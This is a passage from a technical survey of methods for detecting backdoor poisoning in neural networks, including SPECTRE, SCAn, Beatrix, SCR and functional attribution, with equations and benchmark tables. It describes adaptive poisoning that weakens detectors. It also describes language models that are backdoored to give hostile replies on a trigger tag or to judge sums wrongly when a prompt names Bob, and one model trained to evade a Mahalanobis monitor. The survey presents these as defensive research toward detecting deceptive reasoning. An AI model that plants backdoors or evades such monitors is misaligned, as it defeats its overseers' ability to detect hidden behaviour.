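$$\tau = \frac{\tilde h^\top Q\,\tilde h}{\operatorname{tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert-1}\right),$$

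where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of the whitened class and $\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert$ is its largest variance in any direction. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives squared length, and a very large $\alpha$ leaves only the top direction. With their choice of $\alpha=4$, the top direction counts about 55 times as much as one with the normal variance of 1. In one test with 250 poisoned images, this score left 30 of them in the data, compared with 69 for squared length and 97 for the top direction.

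The same score helps choose the target class and $k$. The defender runs the procedure for every class and many values of $k$, whitens each class with the covariance of the images that remain, and picks the combination with the highest average score. This found the right class in every test where the attack success rate was above 33%. SPECTRE thus needs no clean images, but the defender must assume a number of poisoned images and a single target class.

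The table shows how many poisoned images each method removed. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned training image carries one of three pixels, and triggered test images carry all three. The wave attack adds faint stripes across the whole image. The last attack distorts the images but keeps their correct labels.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
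| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 147 | 204 | 486 |
| Three pixels | 125 | 0 | 4 | 122 |
| Wave | 500 | 19 | 151 | 493 |
| Correct labels | 125 | 1 | 17 | 125 |

The clustering method had an advantage in this comparison, because Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster contained more poisoned images. After SPECTRE filtered the training data, the pixel and wave attacks almost never worked.

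These pixel and wave results come from one pair of classes, trucks relabelled as deer, and some other pairs were harder. When dogs with the three-pixel trigger were relabelled as cats, SPECTRE removed only 1 of 125 poisoned images, and the attack still worked 67% of the time after retraining. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the two groups in earlier layers. The same kind of overlap hid nearly all the poisoned images from spectral signatures in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019).

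*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on small synthetic training sets made to replace larger ones, and the results were also inconsistent. SPECTRE separated the poison in a set based on images of house numbers but not in one based on CIFAR-10.

### SCAn: does a class contain one group or two?

All the methods so far judge a class only by its own images, but SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer), a detector by Tang and colleagues, also uses the other classes. It needs a small clean set only to learn how much images of the same class normally differ.

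SCAn treats the feature vector of an image as a sum of two parts:

$$r = \mu_t + e .$$

All images of class $t$ share the identity $\mu_t$, while the variation $e$ differs from image to image. In face recognition, the identity would be the person, and the variation would include the pose, the lighting and a smile. SCAn assumes that $e$ follows the same Gaussian in every class, with mean zero and covariance $S_e$, and that identities follow another Gaussian, with covariance $S_\mu$.

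Expectation-maximization estimates both matrices from the clean set, starting from a guess. Given the current matrices, the expected identity of a class with $m$ clean images and mean feature vector $\bar r$ is

$$\hat\mu = m S_\mu (m S_\mu + S_e)^{-1}\,\bar r ,$$

which is the class mean pulled slightly towards zero, less so when there are many images. Subtracting $\hat\mu$ from each image's features leaves its variation. The algorithm then sets $S_\mu$ to the covariance of the estimated identities and $S_e$ to the covariance of the variations, and repeats.

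SCAn next splits every class of the suspect training set into two groups, much as k-means does. It assigns the images to groups at random, estimates an identity for each group, moves each image to the group with the smaller Mahalanobis distance under $S_e$, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. This distance gives little weight to directions in which images of the same class normally differ a lot.

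A likelihood-ratio test compares one group with two. If $\mu_{j(r)}$ is the identity of the group that holds image $r$, the statistic for class $t$ is

$$J_t=\sum_{r}\Big[(r-\mu_t)^\top S_e^{-1}(r-\mu_t)-(r-\mu_{j(r)})^\top S_e^{-1}(r-\mu_{j(r)})\Big].$$

It measures how much closer the images lie to two centres than to one. Splitting a clean class also brings some improvement, so SCAn looks for classes where the improvement is unusually large:

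$$J_t^*=\frac{|J_t-\operatorname{median}(J)|}{1.4826\,\operatorname{MAD}(J)} .$$

MAD is the median distance of the classes' statistics from their median, and the factor makes it comparable to a standard deviation. SCAn reports a class as infected if $J_t^*$ exceeds $e^2\approx 7.39$, where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms.

This test does not need the poison to be a minority of its class. If $n$ images form two groups whose centres are a Mahalanobis distance $D$ apart, and one group contains a share $c$ of the images, then $J_t$ is roughly $n\,c(1-c)D^2$. For fixed $n$ and $D$, this is largest at $c = 1/2$, where the spectral score fails. The version of SCAn that screens incoming images identifies the poison as the group with fewer images from the clean set.

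Tang and colleagues used cover images to make backdoors that act only on chosen source classes, and tested SCAn on them. On the traffic signs, they poisoned 800 images from one class and added 400 cover images. Classes in that dataset average about 900 images, so the poison made up nearly half of an average target class. The table shows the share of clean classes that each detector wrongly reported when it caught 95% of infected classes.

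| Data | Backdoor | SCAn | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Any source class | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Chosen source class | 0.15% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Any source class | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Chosen source class | 0% | 21.1% |

Tang and colleagues found that activation clustering, judged by silhouette score, failed when the trigger worked only on images from chosen classes. The network must then represent the original object as well as the trigger, so the features of poisoned and clean images mix. Such triggers also raised STRIP's false positive rate on single traffic-sign images from 1.8% to 75.4% at the same detection level, while SCAn's stayed near 0.3%.

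SCAn still identified the target class when clean images amounted to only 0.3% of the data. It also worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned. Tang and colleagues also simulated an attacker who adjusted the trigger over 10,000 rounds of retraining to lower $J^*$, but the month-long search failed.

The assumption of shared variation is most plausible for faces and traffic signs, where lighting and angle change every class in similar ways. It is doubtful for CIFAR-10, since dogs bend and airplanes do not. Ahuja and colleagues found clearly different feature distributions even for handwritten 0s and 1s. SCAn still did well on CIFAR-10, perhaps because it only needs infected classes to stand out from the rest. One warning sign was that, in a face collection, classes that mixed baby and adult pictures of the same person had raised statistics, though still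 well below those of infected classes.

Comparing classes with their median also requires most classes to be clean. With a clean set of 1%, SCAn began to miss infected classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target. Increasing the clean set to 18% was enough to handle 21 infected classes out of 43. Under the next-class rule, every class contains poison, so there may be no outlier to detect.

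### Using the training loss instead of the features

Newer detectors often still use a small set of clean images. Yang and colleagues, for example, assume access to a few labelled clean images in *SCR*. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) use none in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, a setting they describe as the most practical but exceptionally difficult. Their method, HARVEY, relies on networks' tendency to learn poisoned images faster than clean ones.

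HARVEY trains a network on the suspect data and keeps the half of the images with the lowest loss, which should contain most of the poison. It then trains a new network on that half and makes it unlearn the other half. Repeating this produces a network that has learned the backdoor and little else. HARVEY flags the images this network still fits well as suspected poison. These include many clean images of the target class, because the network is now biased towards that class. HARVEY uses an earlier version of the network to recover them, then trains a final network on the images identified as clean.

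Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY mostly with 10% of the training set poisoned, and report attack success below 2% in the worst case. At that rate on CIFAR-10, poisoned images make up half of the target class, the point at which spectral signatures fail. HARVEY still works because it compares losses across the whole training set, where poisoned images remain a small minority. However, it depends on poisoned images being easier to learn than clean ones, which *BackdoorBench* did not find in every BadNets run.

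## Whether poisoned and clean features differ enough to detect

A detector based on deep features can miss poisoned images for two reasons. The network may give poisoned and clean images the same features, in which case no statistical model of those features can separate them. Or the features may differ in a way that the detector's model does not represent. The detector's failure alone is not enough to determine which reason applies.

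Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, ran four filters on CIFAR-10 training sets with 150 poisoned images each. For a trigger blended into the whole picture, activation clustering and SCAn removed none of the poisoned images, spectral signatures removed 54% and SPECTRE removed 96%. The poisoned and clean features must have differed for SPECTRE to find almost all of the poison, even though activation clustering and SCAn did not detect the difference.

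### Beatrix: which neurons are active together

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, argue that many detectors describe features too crudely. They focus mainly on triggers that vary from image to image. In the attack they studied most, a second network generates a trigger for each image, and that trigger usually fails on other images. Such triggers may not shift the features of all images in the same direction, so the centres of the poisoned and clean groups can be close together.

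Their detector, Beatrix, uses the feature maps of a convolutional layer. Each channel of the layer applies one filter across the picture, and its feature map records how strongly the filter responds at each position. With $n$ channels and $m$ positions, the activations form a table $v$ with $n$ rows and $m$ columns. The Gram matrix multiplies every pair of rows position by position and adds up the products:

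$$G = vv^\top, \qquad G_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{m} v_{ik}v_{jk}.$$

The entry $G_{ij}$ is large when channels $i$ and $j$ are strongly active in the same places. Suppose two channels both have the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) on clean images, so $G_{ij} = 2$. If a trigger changes the second channel to (0, 1, 0, 1), the entry drops to 0. Each channel's average activation is still 0.5, so a detector that uses only these averages would miss the change.

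Beatrix also computes higher-order versions, which raise each activation to a power $p$ first:

$$G^p=\left(v^p (v^p)^\top\right)^{1/p}.$$

The outer root applies to each entry. Higher orders give more weight to strong activations. For example, a channel with activations (2, 2, 2, 2) and one with (4, 0, 0, 0) both have a diagonal entry of 16 in the ordinary Gram matrix. At order 2, the first channel's entry is 8 and the second's is 16. Ma and colleagues found that the false positive rate stopped improving at about four orders, and they used four in most tests.

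To score an image, Beatrix compares its Gram entries with those of clean images from the class that the network predicted:

1. For each entry, find the median among the clean images and the MAD, the median distance from it.
2. Treat values within 10 MADs of the median as normal, with a deviation of zero.
3. For a value outside this range, divide its distance from the nearest limit by that limit. If the range is 30 to 70, a value of 105 has a deviation of 0.5.
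4. Average the deviations over all entries and orders, and flag the image if the average exceeds a threshold set on clean images.

Beatrix can also identify which classes contain poison. It splits the images in each class into those it flagged and those it did not, then uses a kernel test to measure how much the two groups differ. The test compares the similarity of images within each group with their similarity across groups, and does not assume any particular distribution. As in SCAn, a class counts as infected if its result is far above the median for all classes.

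### The case against Gaussians

Ma and colleagues applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether data could plausibly come from a Gaussian. About 60% of the features failed at the 95% confidence level. They also object to SCAn's assumption that clean and poisoned images vary around their centres in the same way. If clean features have mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $S_c$, and triggered features have $\mu_t$ and $S_t$, the expected difference between their first-order Gram features is

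$$\mu_c\mu_c^\top-\mu_t\mu_t^\top+S_c-S_t.$$

When the means are equal, the first two terms cancel, but a difference in covariance remains. SCAn cannot use that difference because it models both groups with the same covariance.

This is a stronger argument against a shared covariance than against Gaussians. Two Gaussians with equal means but different covariances also assign different likelihoods to an image, and Ahuja and colleagues had already fitted a separate covariance to each class. Only the higher orders add information that a Gaussian lacks. A Gaussian can also be useful for detection when the features fail a normality test, as SCAn's results on fixed triggers show.

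The table gives F1 scores in per cent. Ma and colleagues gave Beatrix 30 clean images per class.

| Task | Data | SCAn, fixed trigger | Beatrix, fixed trigger | SCAn, varying trigger | Beatrix, varying trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find infected classes | Traffic signs | 96.2 | 96.8 | 36.9 | 91.1 |
| Find infected classes | CIFAR-10 | 91.4 | 92.7 | 47.1 | 90.9 |
| Screen single images | Traffic signs | 91.4 | 98.1 | 75.3 | 99.8 |
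| Screen single images | CIFAR-10 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 33.0 | 97.2 |

Beatrix and SCAn were similar at finding infected classes when triggers were fixed, but Beatrix did much better when triggers varied. For traffic signs, Ma and colleagues trained 43 backdoored networks, one for each possible target class. The reported rates imply that Beatrix found 41 of the 43 infected classes and wrongly flagged 6 clean ones, while SCAn found 19 and wrongly flagged 41 clean ones.

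The activations of triggered images therefore differed from those of clean images, and SCAn missed much of the difference. However, Beatrix differs from SCAn in its features, its score and its test for infected classes, so the comparison cannot show that the Gaussian assumption caused SCAn's failure. SPECTRE also relies on a Gaussian model, but Ma and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. When Qi and colleagues tested it on the same kind of varying trigger, it removed 99.8% of the poisoned images. However, their attacker could only add images to the training set. In the attack that Ma and colleagues describe, the trigger generator trains together with the classifier, which may make the triggers harder to detect.

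### The reply for Gaussians

A Gaussian model has far fewer parameters than Beatrix. For 512 features, it has a shared covariance matrix with 131,328 distinct entries, plus a mean with 512 entries for each class. For a layer with 512 channels and Gram matrices of four orders, Beatrix estimates a median and a median absolute deviation for each of 525,312 entries, which is more than a million numbers per class. Beatrix can estimate these from 30 images because it treats each entry separately and never inverts a matrix. But the entries are not independent. One unusual channel affects 512 entries at every order, so the score counts the same anomaly many times, whereas a Gaussian model corrects for such overlap through its covariance matrix.

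The score from a Gaussian is also easier to interpret. If the $n$ features of clean images are Gaussian, their squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-square distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom, so a defender can calculate how often a clean image would exceed any threshold. A Beatrix score of 0.5 means little until the defender compares it with the scores of clean images. This advantage shrinks when the features are not Gaussian, because the calculated rate can be badly wrong.

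More flexible models are not always better at detection. Kernel density estimation, which also avoids the Gaussian assumption, worked poorly on the watermark trigger that Jin and colleagues tested. And in *SCR*, Yang and colleagues got very good results with about the simplest Gaussian model possible. They first remove ordinary variation. For each training image, they find the weighted average of clean images from the same class that best matches its features, and subtract it. They then model what is left, the residual $r$, as a mixture of two Gaussians:

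$$p(r\mid c)=(1-\pi_c)\,\mathcal N(r;\,0,I)+\pi_c\,\mathcal N(r;\,u_c,I).$$

Clean images should have residuals centred on zero. Poisoned images, a share $\pi_c$ of class $c$, should have residuals centred on a common shift $u_c$. The covariance is the identity matrix $I$, so there is nothing to estimate except the shift and the share. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

$$u_c^\top r-\tfrac12\lVert u_c\rVert^2,$$

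which depends on the image only through how far its residual points in the direction of the shift. The method looks for classes with an unusually large shift and flags images only there.

Yang and colleagues compared this method with Beatrix and SCAn on twelve attacks for CIFAR-10 and nine for each of the other data sets. The table gives true positive rates as percentages. SCAn's averages include a zero for each attack where it did not find the infected class. The ISSBA attack adds a different faint pattern to each image.

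| Data | SCAn, average | Beatrix, average | SCR, average | SCAn, ISSBA | Beatrix, ISSBA | SCR, ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.0 | 81.2 | 99.7 | 95.9 | 87.9 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.9 | 37.4 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 6.3 | 100.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 65.7 | 53.7 | 99.8 | 97.1 | 87.9 | 99.9 |

On average, Beatrix did better than SCAn only on CIFAR-10, and it did worse than SCAn on ISSBA in all three data sets. Its advantage on varying triggers is therefore not general. Beatrix may do worse on ISSBA because ISSBA hides the same piece of text in every poisoned image. The visible patterns differ, but the network may learn a common feature that shifts all the images in a similar direction. The triggers in the main tests by Ma and colleagues may have less in common.

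Most of SCR's success depended on what it subtracted. With the plain class mean in place of the matched average, its average true positive rate fell to 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and 44.4% on Tiny ImageNet. Scoring images by the residual's length alone, without its direction, gave 70.2% and 25.5%. In one CIFAR-10 example, clean and poisoned images overlapped in a two-dimensional plot of the original features but were much more clearly separated after the subtraction. A detector can thus fail because ordinary differences between images of the same class, such as dogs, hide the trigger, even if its assumption about the shape of the distribution is good enough.

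### Why a difference usually exists

Latent separability is the assumption that the poisoned and clean images of a target class form distinct groups in deep-feature space, while every other class forms a single group. Qi and colleagues found clear separation in all six existing attacks they examined, including two with varying triggers.

One explanation for why poisoned and clean features differ is that, to make the network label a cat as a dog, the trigger must outweigh everything in the image that indicates a cat. The network therefore learns a very strong response to the trigger, and only poisoned images produce that response.

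The other explanation is shortcut learning, the tendency of networks to rely on a simple cue that predicts the label, such as the trigger, instead of the features people would use. Recognising dogs and recognising the trigger are almost unrelated tasks that lead to the same label. Suppose the last hidden layer has one neuron that responds to parts of dogs and another that responds to the trigger, and the score for "dog" is their sum. A real dog might have activations of (6, 0) and a triggered cat (0, 10). Both get the label "dog", but their features are far apart, and the training loss does not reward the network for bringing them closer.

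Training does not reward the network for keeping poisoned and clean features apart, so they only tend to separate, and an attacker may be able to weaken that tendency. Qi and colleagues showed that poisoning designed to evade these defences can reduce the separation enough to defeat spectral signatures, activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE. Some difference between the features remained, though, and detection recovered as the number of poisoned images grew.

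Later detectors have used a small remaining difference between poisoned and clean images that the original four filters failed to detect. On all three data sets, the SCR method found at least 98.6% of the images poisoned by Adaptive-Blend, one of the attacks that Qi and colleagues designed. PSBD, which looks for stable predictions instead of separate groups, also found most of them on CIFAR-10.

### Detection without assumptions

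According to *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, detecting a trigger is ill-defined without assumptions, because the trigger is another feature of the data. In classical robust statistics, the defender assumes something about the clean data, for example that they are roughly Gaussian, and treats points that do not fit as outliers, but nobody has a comparable description of natural images.

The researchers therefore classify defences by what they assume, and describe how each assumption can fail:

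- Filters such as spectral signatures assume latent separability, which a careful attacker can weaken.
- Some defences assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape. A hat pasted on a cat meets neither condition.
- Others assume that training on poisoned images does not improve accuracy on clean ones. Poisoned images with correct labels can break this assumption.
- Defences with mathematical guarantees may assume that common features are enough for good accuracy, but networks also need features that occur in only a few images.

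Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved a formal version of the argument in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They considered a universal detector, one that must work for every pair of clean and poisoned distributions that overlap by no more than a small amount $\beta$. They even gave the detector the exact clean distribution. If the number of possible images is infinite, no such detector can guarantee better results than chance. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, with $\beta=0.001$, guaranteeing an error of at most 10% would require a training set of at least $10^{3697}$ images.

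Suppose clean data are spread evenly over an enormous collection of possible images, and poisoned data are spread evenly over a randomly chosen thousandth of it. The distributions overlap by only 0.1%, but a sample from either is a list of random images. The only clue is that images start to repeat sooner in samples from the smaller collection. With so many possible images, a sample of realistic size contains no repeats, so it can't show which distribution it came from.

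Real poisoned images are very different from those in the example, which have no trigger or false labels and so would not create a backdoor. The theorem does not require the attack to succeed. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) assumes that the attacker trains the model and chooses its random first-layer weights, so its result does not apply to an attacker who can only poison data.

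### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* proposes an assumption tied to the attack's success. Let $g(k)$ be the average output of the network for the training label, on images that have a certain feature, when exactly $k$ other images with that feature are in the training set. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k).$$

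A rare dog breed is a strong feature because a few pictures of it can greatly improve a classifier's recognition of that breed, while grass is a weak one because another picture containing it changes little. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that occurs in the same number of images. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one instead.

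The detector estimates how much each training image affects the prediction for every other. The researchers trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the poisoned CIFAR-10 set. For each image $z$, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the network's output from the list of images included in training. Its weight $w_{z,i}$ measures how much including image $i$ raises the output for $z$. For a feature shared by a group $A$ of $p$ images out of $n$, the strength is approximately

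$$\frac1p\sum_{z\in A}\left[\frac1p\sum_{i\in A}w_{z,i}-\frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i\notin A}w_{z,i}\right].$$

This value is large if the images in the group help the network learn each other's labels more than outside images do. Poisoned images should form such a group because the same rule determines all their labels, so training on one helps the network learn the labels of the others.

Finding the best group exactly would take too much computation, so the detector starts from random groups and keeps swapping images in and out as long as the total improves. It repeats this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes and gives high scores to images that often end up in the final groups. The defender then removes the 10% of images with the highest scores and retrains.

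The researchers tested eight attacks, four with false labels and four with correct ones, at poison rates from 1.5% to 10%. To check the assumption, they measured how well strength separated poisoned images from clean ones when they already knew which group was poisoned. The AUROC was at least 97% for seven attacks but only 60.9% for the other, which used false labels and a 5% poison rate. Half of that training set contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough for the network to learn the trigger, so adding another had almost no effect. When the researchers trained on random 30% subsets instead, the AUROC rose to 99.3%.

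This failure can happen because a successful attack guarantees only that the trigger's strength is high at some number of poisoned images between zero and the full amount, which may not be the number in the random subsets. A defender who does not know the poison rate would have to try several subset sizes and train a separate set of networks for each.

Searching for the poisoned group also lost some information. In one setting, the AUROC was 98.0% when the poisoned group was known and 74.4% for the detector's own scores. Filtering still worked well. Without it, the networks correctly classified 11% to 76% of triggered images, depending on the attack. After filtering and retraining, they correctly classified 83% to 85% in all eight settings, while accuracy on clean images fell by about one to three percentage points.

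Another filter, inverse self-paced learning, assumes that poisoned images do not help with clean ones. It did slightly better in six of the settings, but in the other two, where the poisoned images had correct labels, accuracy on triggered images reached only 82.3% and 71.3%. With SPECTRE, that accuracy was 20.2% in the first setting, although SPECTRE had removed nearly all the poison in the six existing attacks that Qi and colleagues tested. The two studies used different networks and poison rates, so a filter that works well in one setup may fail in another.

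The strongest-feature detector does not test whether a data set is poisoned. It removes a fixed share of the images, so on clean data it would delete those with the strongest natural features.

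## Trusted clean data, thresholds and false alarms

Most detectors use trusted images twice, first to learn what is normal and then to set the score threshold for flagging an image. Researchers have tested detectors with very different amounts of trusted data, and only some methods need labels.

| Detector | Trusted images | Labels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density for each class | Half of a clean held-out set | Yes | Estimate each class's mean and covariance |
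| PSBD | 5% of the training-set size | No | Choose the dropout rate and threshold |
| SCAn | 1% to 10% of the training-set size | Yes | Estimate how images of one class differ |
| Bayesian network without the backdoor | Enough to train a classifier | Yes | Train the network |

The Bayesian network depends most on trusted clean data because it learns the backdoor from any poisoned data it trains on. PSBD, which flags predictions that barely change under dropout, needs the least human work because its reference images need no labels.

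Even unlabelled images have to be free of the trigger, which is hard to check. A person can spot a cat labelled "dog" but may not notice WaNet's slight warping, and checking labels won't reveal a trigger in a correctly labelled picture of a dog. In practice the defender has to trust the source of the images, perhaps because staff took the photographs.

### Small, shifted and poisoned reference sets

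A defender with too few images cannot invert the covariance matrix of a class. SCAn needs fewer because it pools images from all classes. Tang and colleagues found that 0.3% of the data was enough, which would be 150 images for CIFAR-10.

A small set also makes the threshold unreliable. Suppose a defender scores 100 clean images and sets the threshold at the most suspicious one, hoping to flag about 1% of clean images. There is a 13% chance ($0.98^{100}$) that it will actually flag more than 2%. With 1,000 images and the threshold at the tenth most suspicious, that chance drops to about 0.5%. PSBD sets its threshold at the 25th percentile, which is easier to estimate, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points for 300 images and 0.9 for 2,500.

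More reference images do not help if they differ from the images the detector will later score. If clean scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 5% of the reference images, a shift of half a standard deviation towards the suspicious side raises the false positive rate to 13%, and a shift of a full standard deviation raises it to 26%.

Poison in the reference set can hide the attack. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reference images carry the trigger and have the 20 most suspicious scores. A threshold that flags the top 1% will then fall in the middle of the triggered images' scores, and the detector will miss about half of them. A looser threshold is safer. If 5% of PSBD's reference images were poisoned and had the lowest scores, its 25th percentile threshold would still lie among the clean images, at about their 21st percentile. SCAn, which uses its clean set to estimate a covariance rather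 than to set a threshold, tolerated up to 17% poison in that set.

### Attributing a prediction to trusted images

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) evaluates how well trusted images can explain a prediction, instead of measuring distances in feature space. Mechanistic anomaly detection means noticing when a network reaches its output through unusual internal processing, even if the output looks normal. For example, a backdoored network may label one image "airplane" because it shows wings and another because it contains a trigger.

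Their method makes many small changes to the network's weights and records which images' losses rise and fall together. If a change weakens the response to wings, the loss should rise for most airplanes. It should hardly change for a triggered cat that the network also labels "airplane", because that prediction depends on the response to the trigger. No trusted image depends on that response. The procedure is:

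1. Split the clean images into a set that guides the weight changes and a set for comparison. On CIFAR-10, each had 2,500 images.
2. Run the original network on all comparison and test images, and treat its predicted classes as their labels. The true labels of incoming images are unknown.
3. Starting from the trained weights $w^*$, make a long series of small changes:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\left[\frac{n\beta}{m}\nabla L_B(w_t)+\gamma(w_t-w^*)\right]+\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t$$

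4. After each change, record the loss on every comparison and test image. Lyons Keenan and colleagues made 2,000 changes and discarded the first 250, which left 1,750 losses per image.
5. Calculate the correlation between the test image's losses and those of each comparison image.
6. Average the correlations and flag the test image if the result is low. One variant averages within each class and keeps the highest average, since a clean image only has to match one class.

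In step 3, $L_B$ is the loss on a batch of $m$ of the $n$ images in the guiding set. The first term in brackets lowers this loss, the second pulls the weights back towards $w^*$, and $\eta_t$ is random noise. $\epsilon$ sets the step size, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the two terms.

This procedure draws approximate samples from a Bayesian posterior restricted to the neighbourhood of the trained weights. The method is therefore related to BALD, but it measures whether the draws affect an image in the same way as trusted images, rather than how much the draws disagree about that one image. Correlation ignores the size of the changes, so a triggered image can stand out whether its prediction is unusually stable or unusually unstable, and the defender does not need to know in advance which to expect.

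The theoretical argument starts from an approximation for the covariance between the losses on images $z$ and $z'$:

$$\operatorname{Cov}[\ell(z),\ell(z')]\approx\nabla\ell(z)^\top(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}\nabla\ell(z')$$

The matrix $H$ describes how the loss on trusted images curves as the weights change. A small change in the weights affects this loss greatly in sharp directions and very little in flat ones. A backdoor leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that it must lie mainly in flat directions. If the gradients for clean and triggered images lie in entirely separate sets of these directions, their covariance is zero.

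The test used a network with about 12,500 weights, trained on shrunken MNIST digits. For clean images, 208 directions held 90% of the squared gradient, compared with 1,605 for triggered images. However, the network was trained on clean images first and the backdoor was added afterwards, which may have separated clean and triggered images more than ordinary poisoning would. The theory predicts detection if a certain ratio exceeds 1, and here it was only 1.15. The derivation is meant as intuition, since the approximation is not strictly valid for real neural networks.

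### Why they test on backdoors

Lyons Keenan and colleagues are interested in abnormal processing more broadly, including deceptive reasoning. Researchers cannot reliably obtain models in which deceptive reasoning arises naturally, so they lack examples to test a detector on. With a backdoor, the experimenter knows which inputs cause the abnormal processing and can count how many the detector catches. Researchers hope that methods that work on backdoors will also work on problems that nobody planted.

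One of their experiments goes beyond backdoors. A language model had learned to judge sums correctly when the prompt named Alice and by a wrong rule when it named Bob. With only Alice's sums as trusted data, a variant of the method perfectly separated Bob's sums from Alice's. But the name in the prompt also differed, so the method could have been partly detecting unusual input rather than unusual reasoning.

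### Results on image backdoors

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of attack and data set from BackdoorBench, mostly at a poison rate of 5%. They used a score called the defence effectiveness rating:

$$\mathrm{DER}=\tfrac12\left[1+\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}})\right]$$

Here $\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}$ is the drop in attack success rate and $\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}}$ is the drop in clean accuracy. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. A clean image that a detector rejects counts as a classification error.

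| Data | STRIP | Average correlation | Best class, correlation | Best class, concordance | Comparing test images too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| Traffic signs | 0.824 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 tests | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

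Concordance is a form of correlation that also penalises differences in the size of the losses. The method in the last column needs a whole batch of test images at once because it also uses similarities among them. STRIP had the highest overall average of the seven existing defences in the comparison.

Attribution did better than STRIP on average, but these scores overstate what a defender could achieve, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave each detector, including STRIP, its highest score, which requires triggered images. The choice of variant also matters. Average correlation was the best of the three single-image variants on traffic signs but the worst on Tiny ImageNet, where it scored 0.500 against one attack, no better than having no defence.

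A detector can also score well despite many false alarms. If an attack always works and the detector stops it completely, the detector can score 0.93 even if clean accuracy falls by 14 percentage points. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the best single-image variant averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the strongest existing defence. Weak attacks may partly explain these lower scores, because a defence cannot prevent attacks that would have failed anyway. If triggered images reach the target class only 30% of the time, the highest possible score is 0.65.

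The language-model experiments included a feature density, but the image experiments did not. A small model learned to give a hostile reply whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 94.3%, and attribution had 100%. The researchers then trained another model with a penalty that made its activations look normal to a Mahalanobis detector. The distance's AUROC fell to 66.0%, while attribution stayed at 100%. This is good evidence that attribution does not depend on visible differences in features, though the penalty did not target attribution itself, which an attacker who controls training could try to do.

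### How much attribution depends on its trusted images

Attribution requires images that the network classifies correctly and in the normal way. A picture of a real dog with a trigger fails the second condition. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested several flawed comparison sets on a CIFAR-10 network with a blended trigger. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

| Comparison set | Average correlation | Best class, correlation |
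|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.4 | 99.7 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 97.9 | 98.8 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 93.1 | 87.8 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 98.3 | 99.7 |
| Strong random noise on all images | 98.5 | 71.7 |

A different trigger did almost no harm, since those images depend on other weights. The same trigger hurt the best-class score more than the plain average. If all the triggered comparison images are grouped under the target class, they make up about a third of that class but only 5% of the whole set. Noise also hurt the best-class score far more, so a defender with poor-quality reference images would do better with the plain average.

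The comparison set can be small. With 50 images, the best-class score still had an AUROC of 98.8%, and using more than 250 helped little. But the method needs more clean data in total, because it uses a separate set of images to guide the weight changes.

### Choosing a threshold

Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest two ways to set a threshold. The defender can choose an acceptable false positive rate, such as 5%, and set the threshold at the score that produces that rate on trusted images. Or the defender can update the threshold using running statistics of incoming scores. A moving threshold adjusts to gradual changes in the inputs, but an attacker who sends many triggered images might shift it.

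Calibrating the detector's threshold on clean images controls only the false positive rate. The defender cannot measure the share of triggered images the detector misses without some triggered images to test.

Li and colleagues describe PSBD's threshold as roughly the share of clean training data that the defender is willing to lose. On CIFAR-10, PSBD flags an average of 99.4% of poisoned images and 13.6% of clean ones. Applied to 50,000 training images, these rates give the following numbers.

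| Poison rate | Poisoned images flagged | Poisoned images missed | Clean images flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,970 | 30 | 6,120 | 45% |
| 1% | 497 | 3 | 6,732 | 7% |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 6,800 | 0% |

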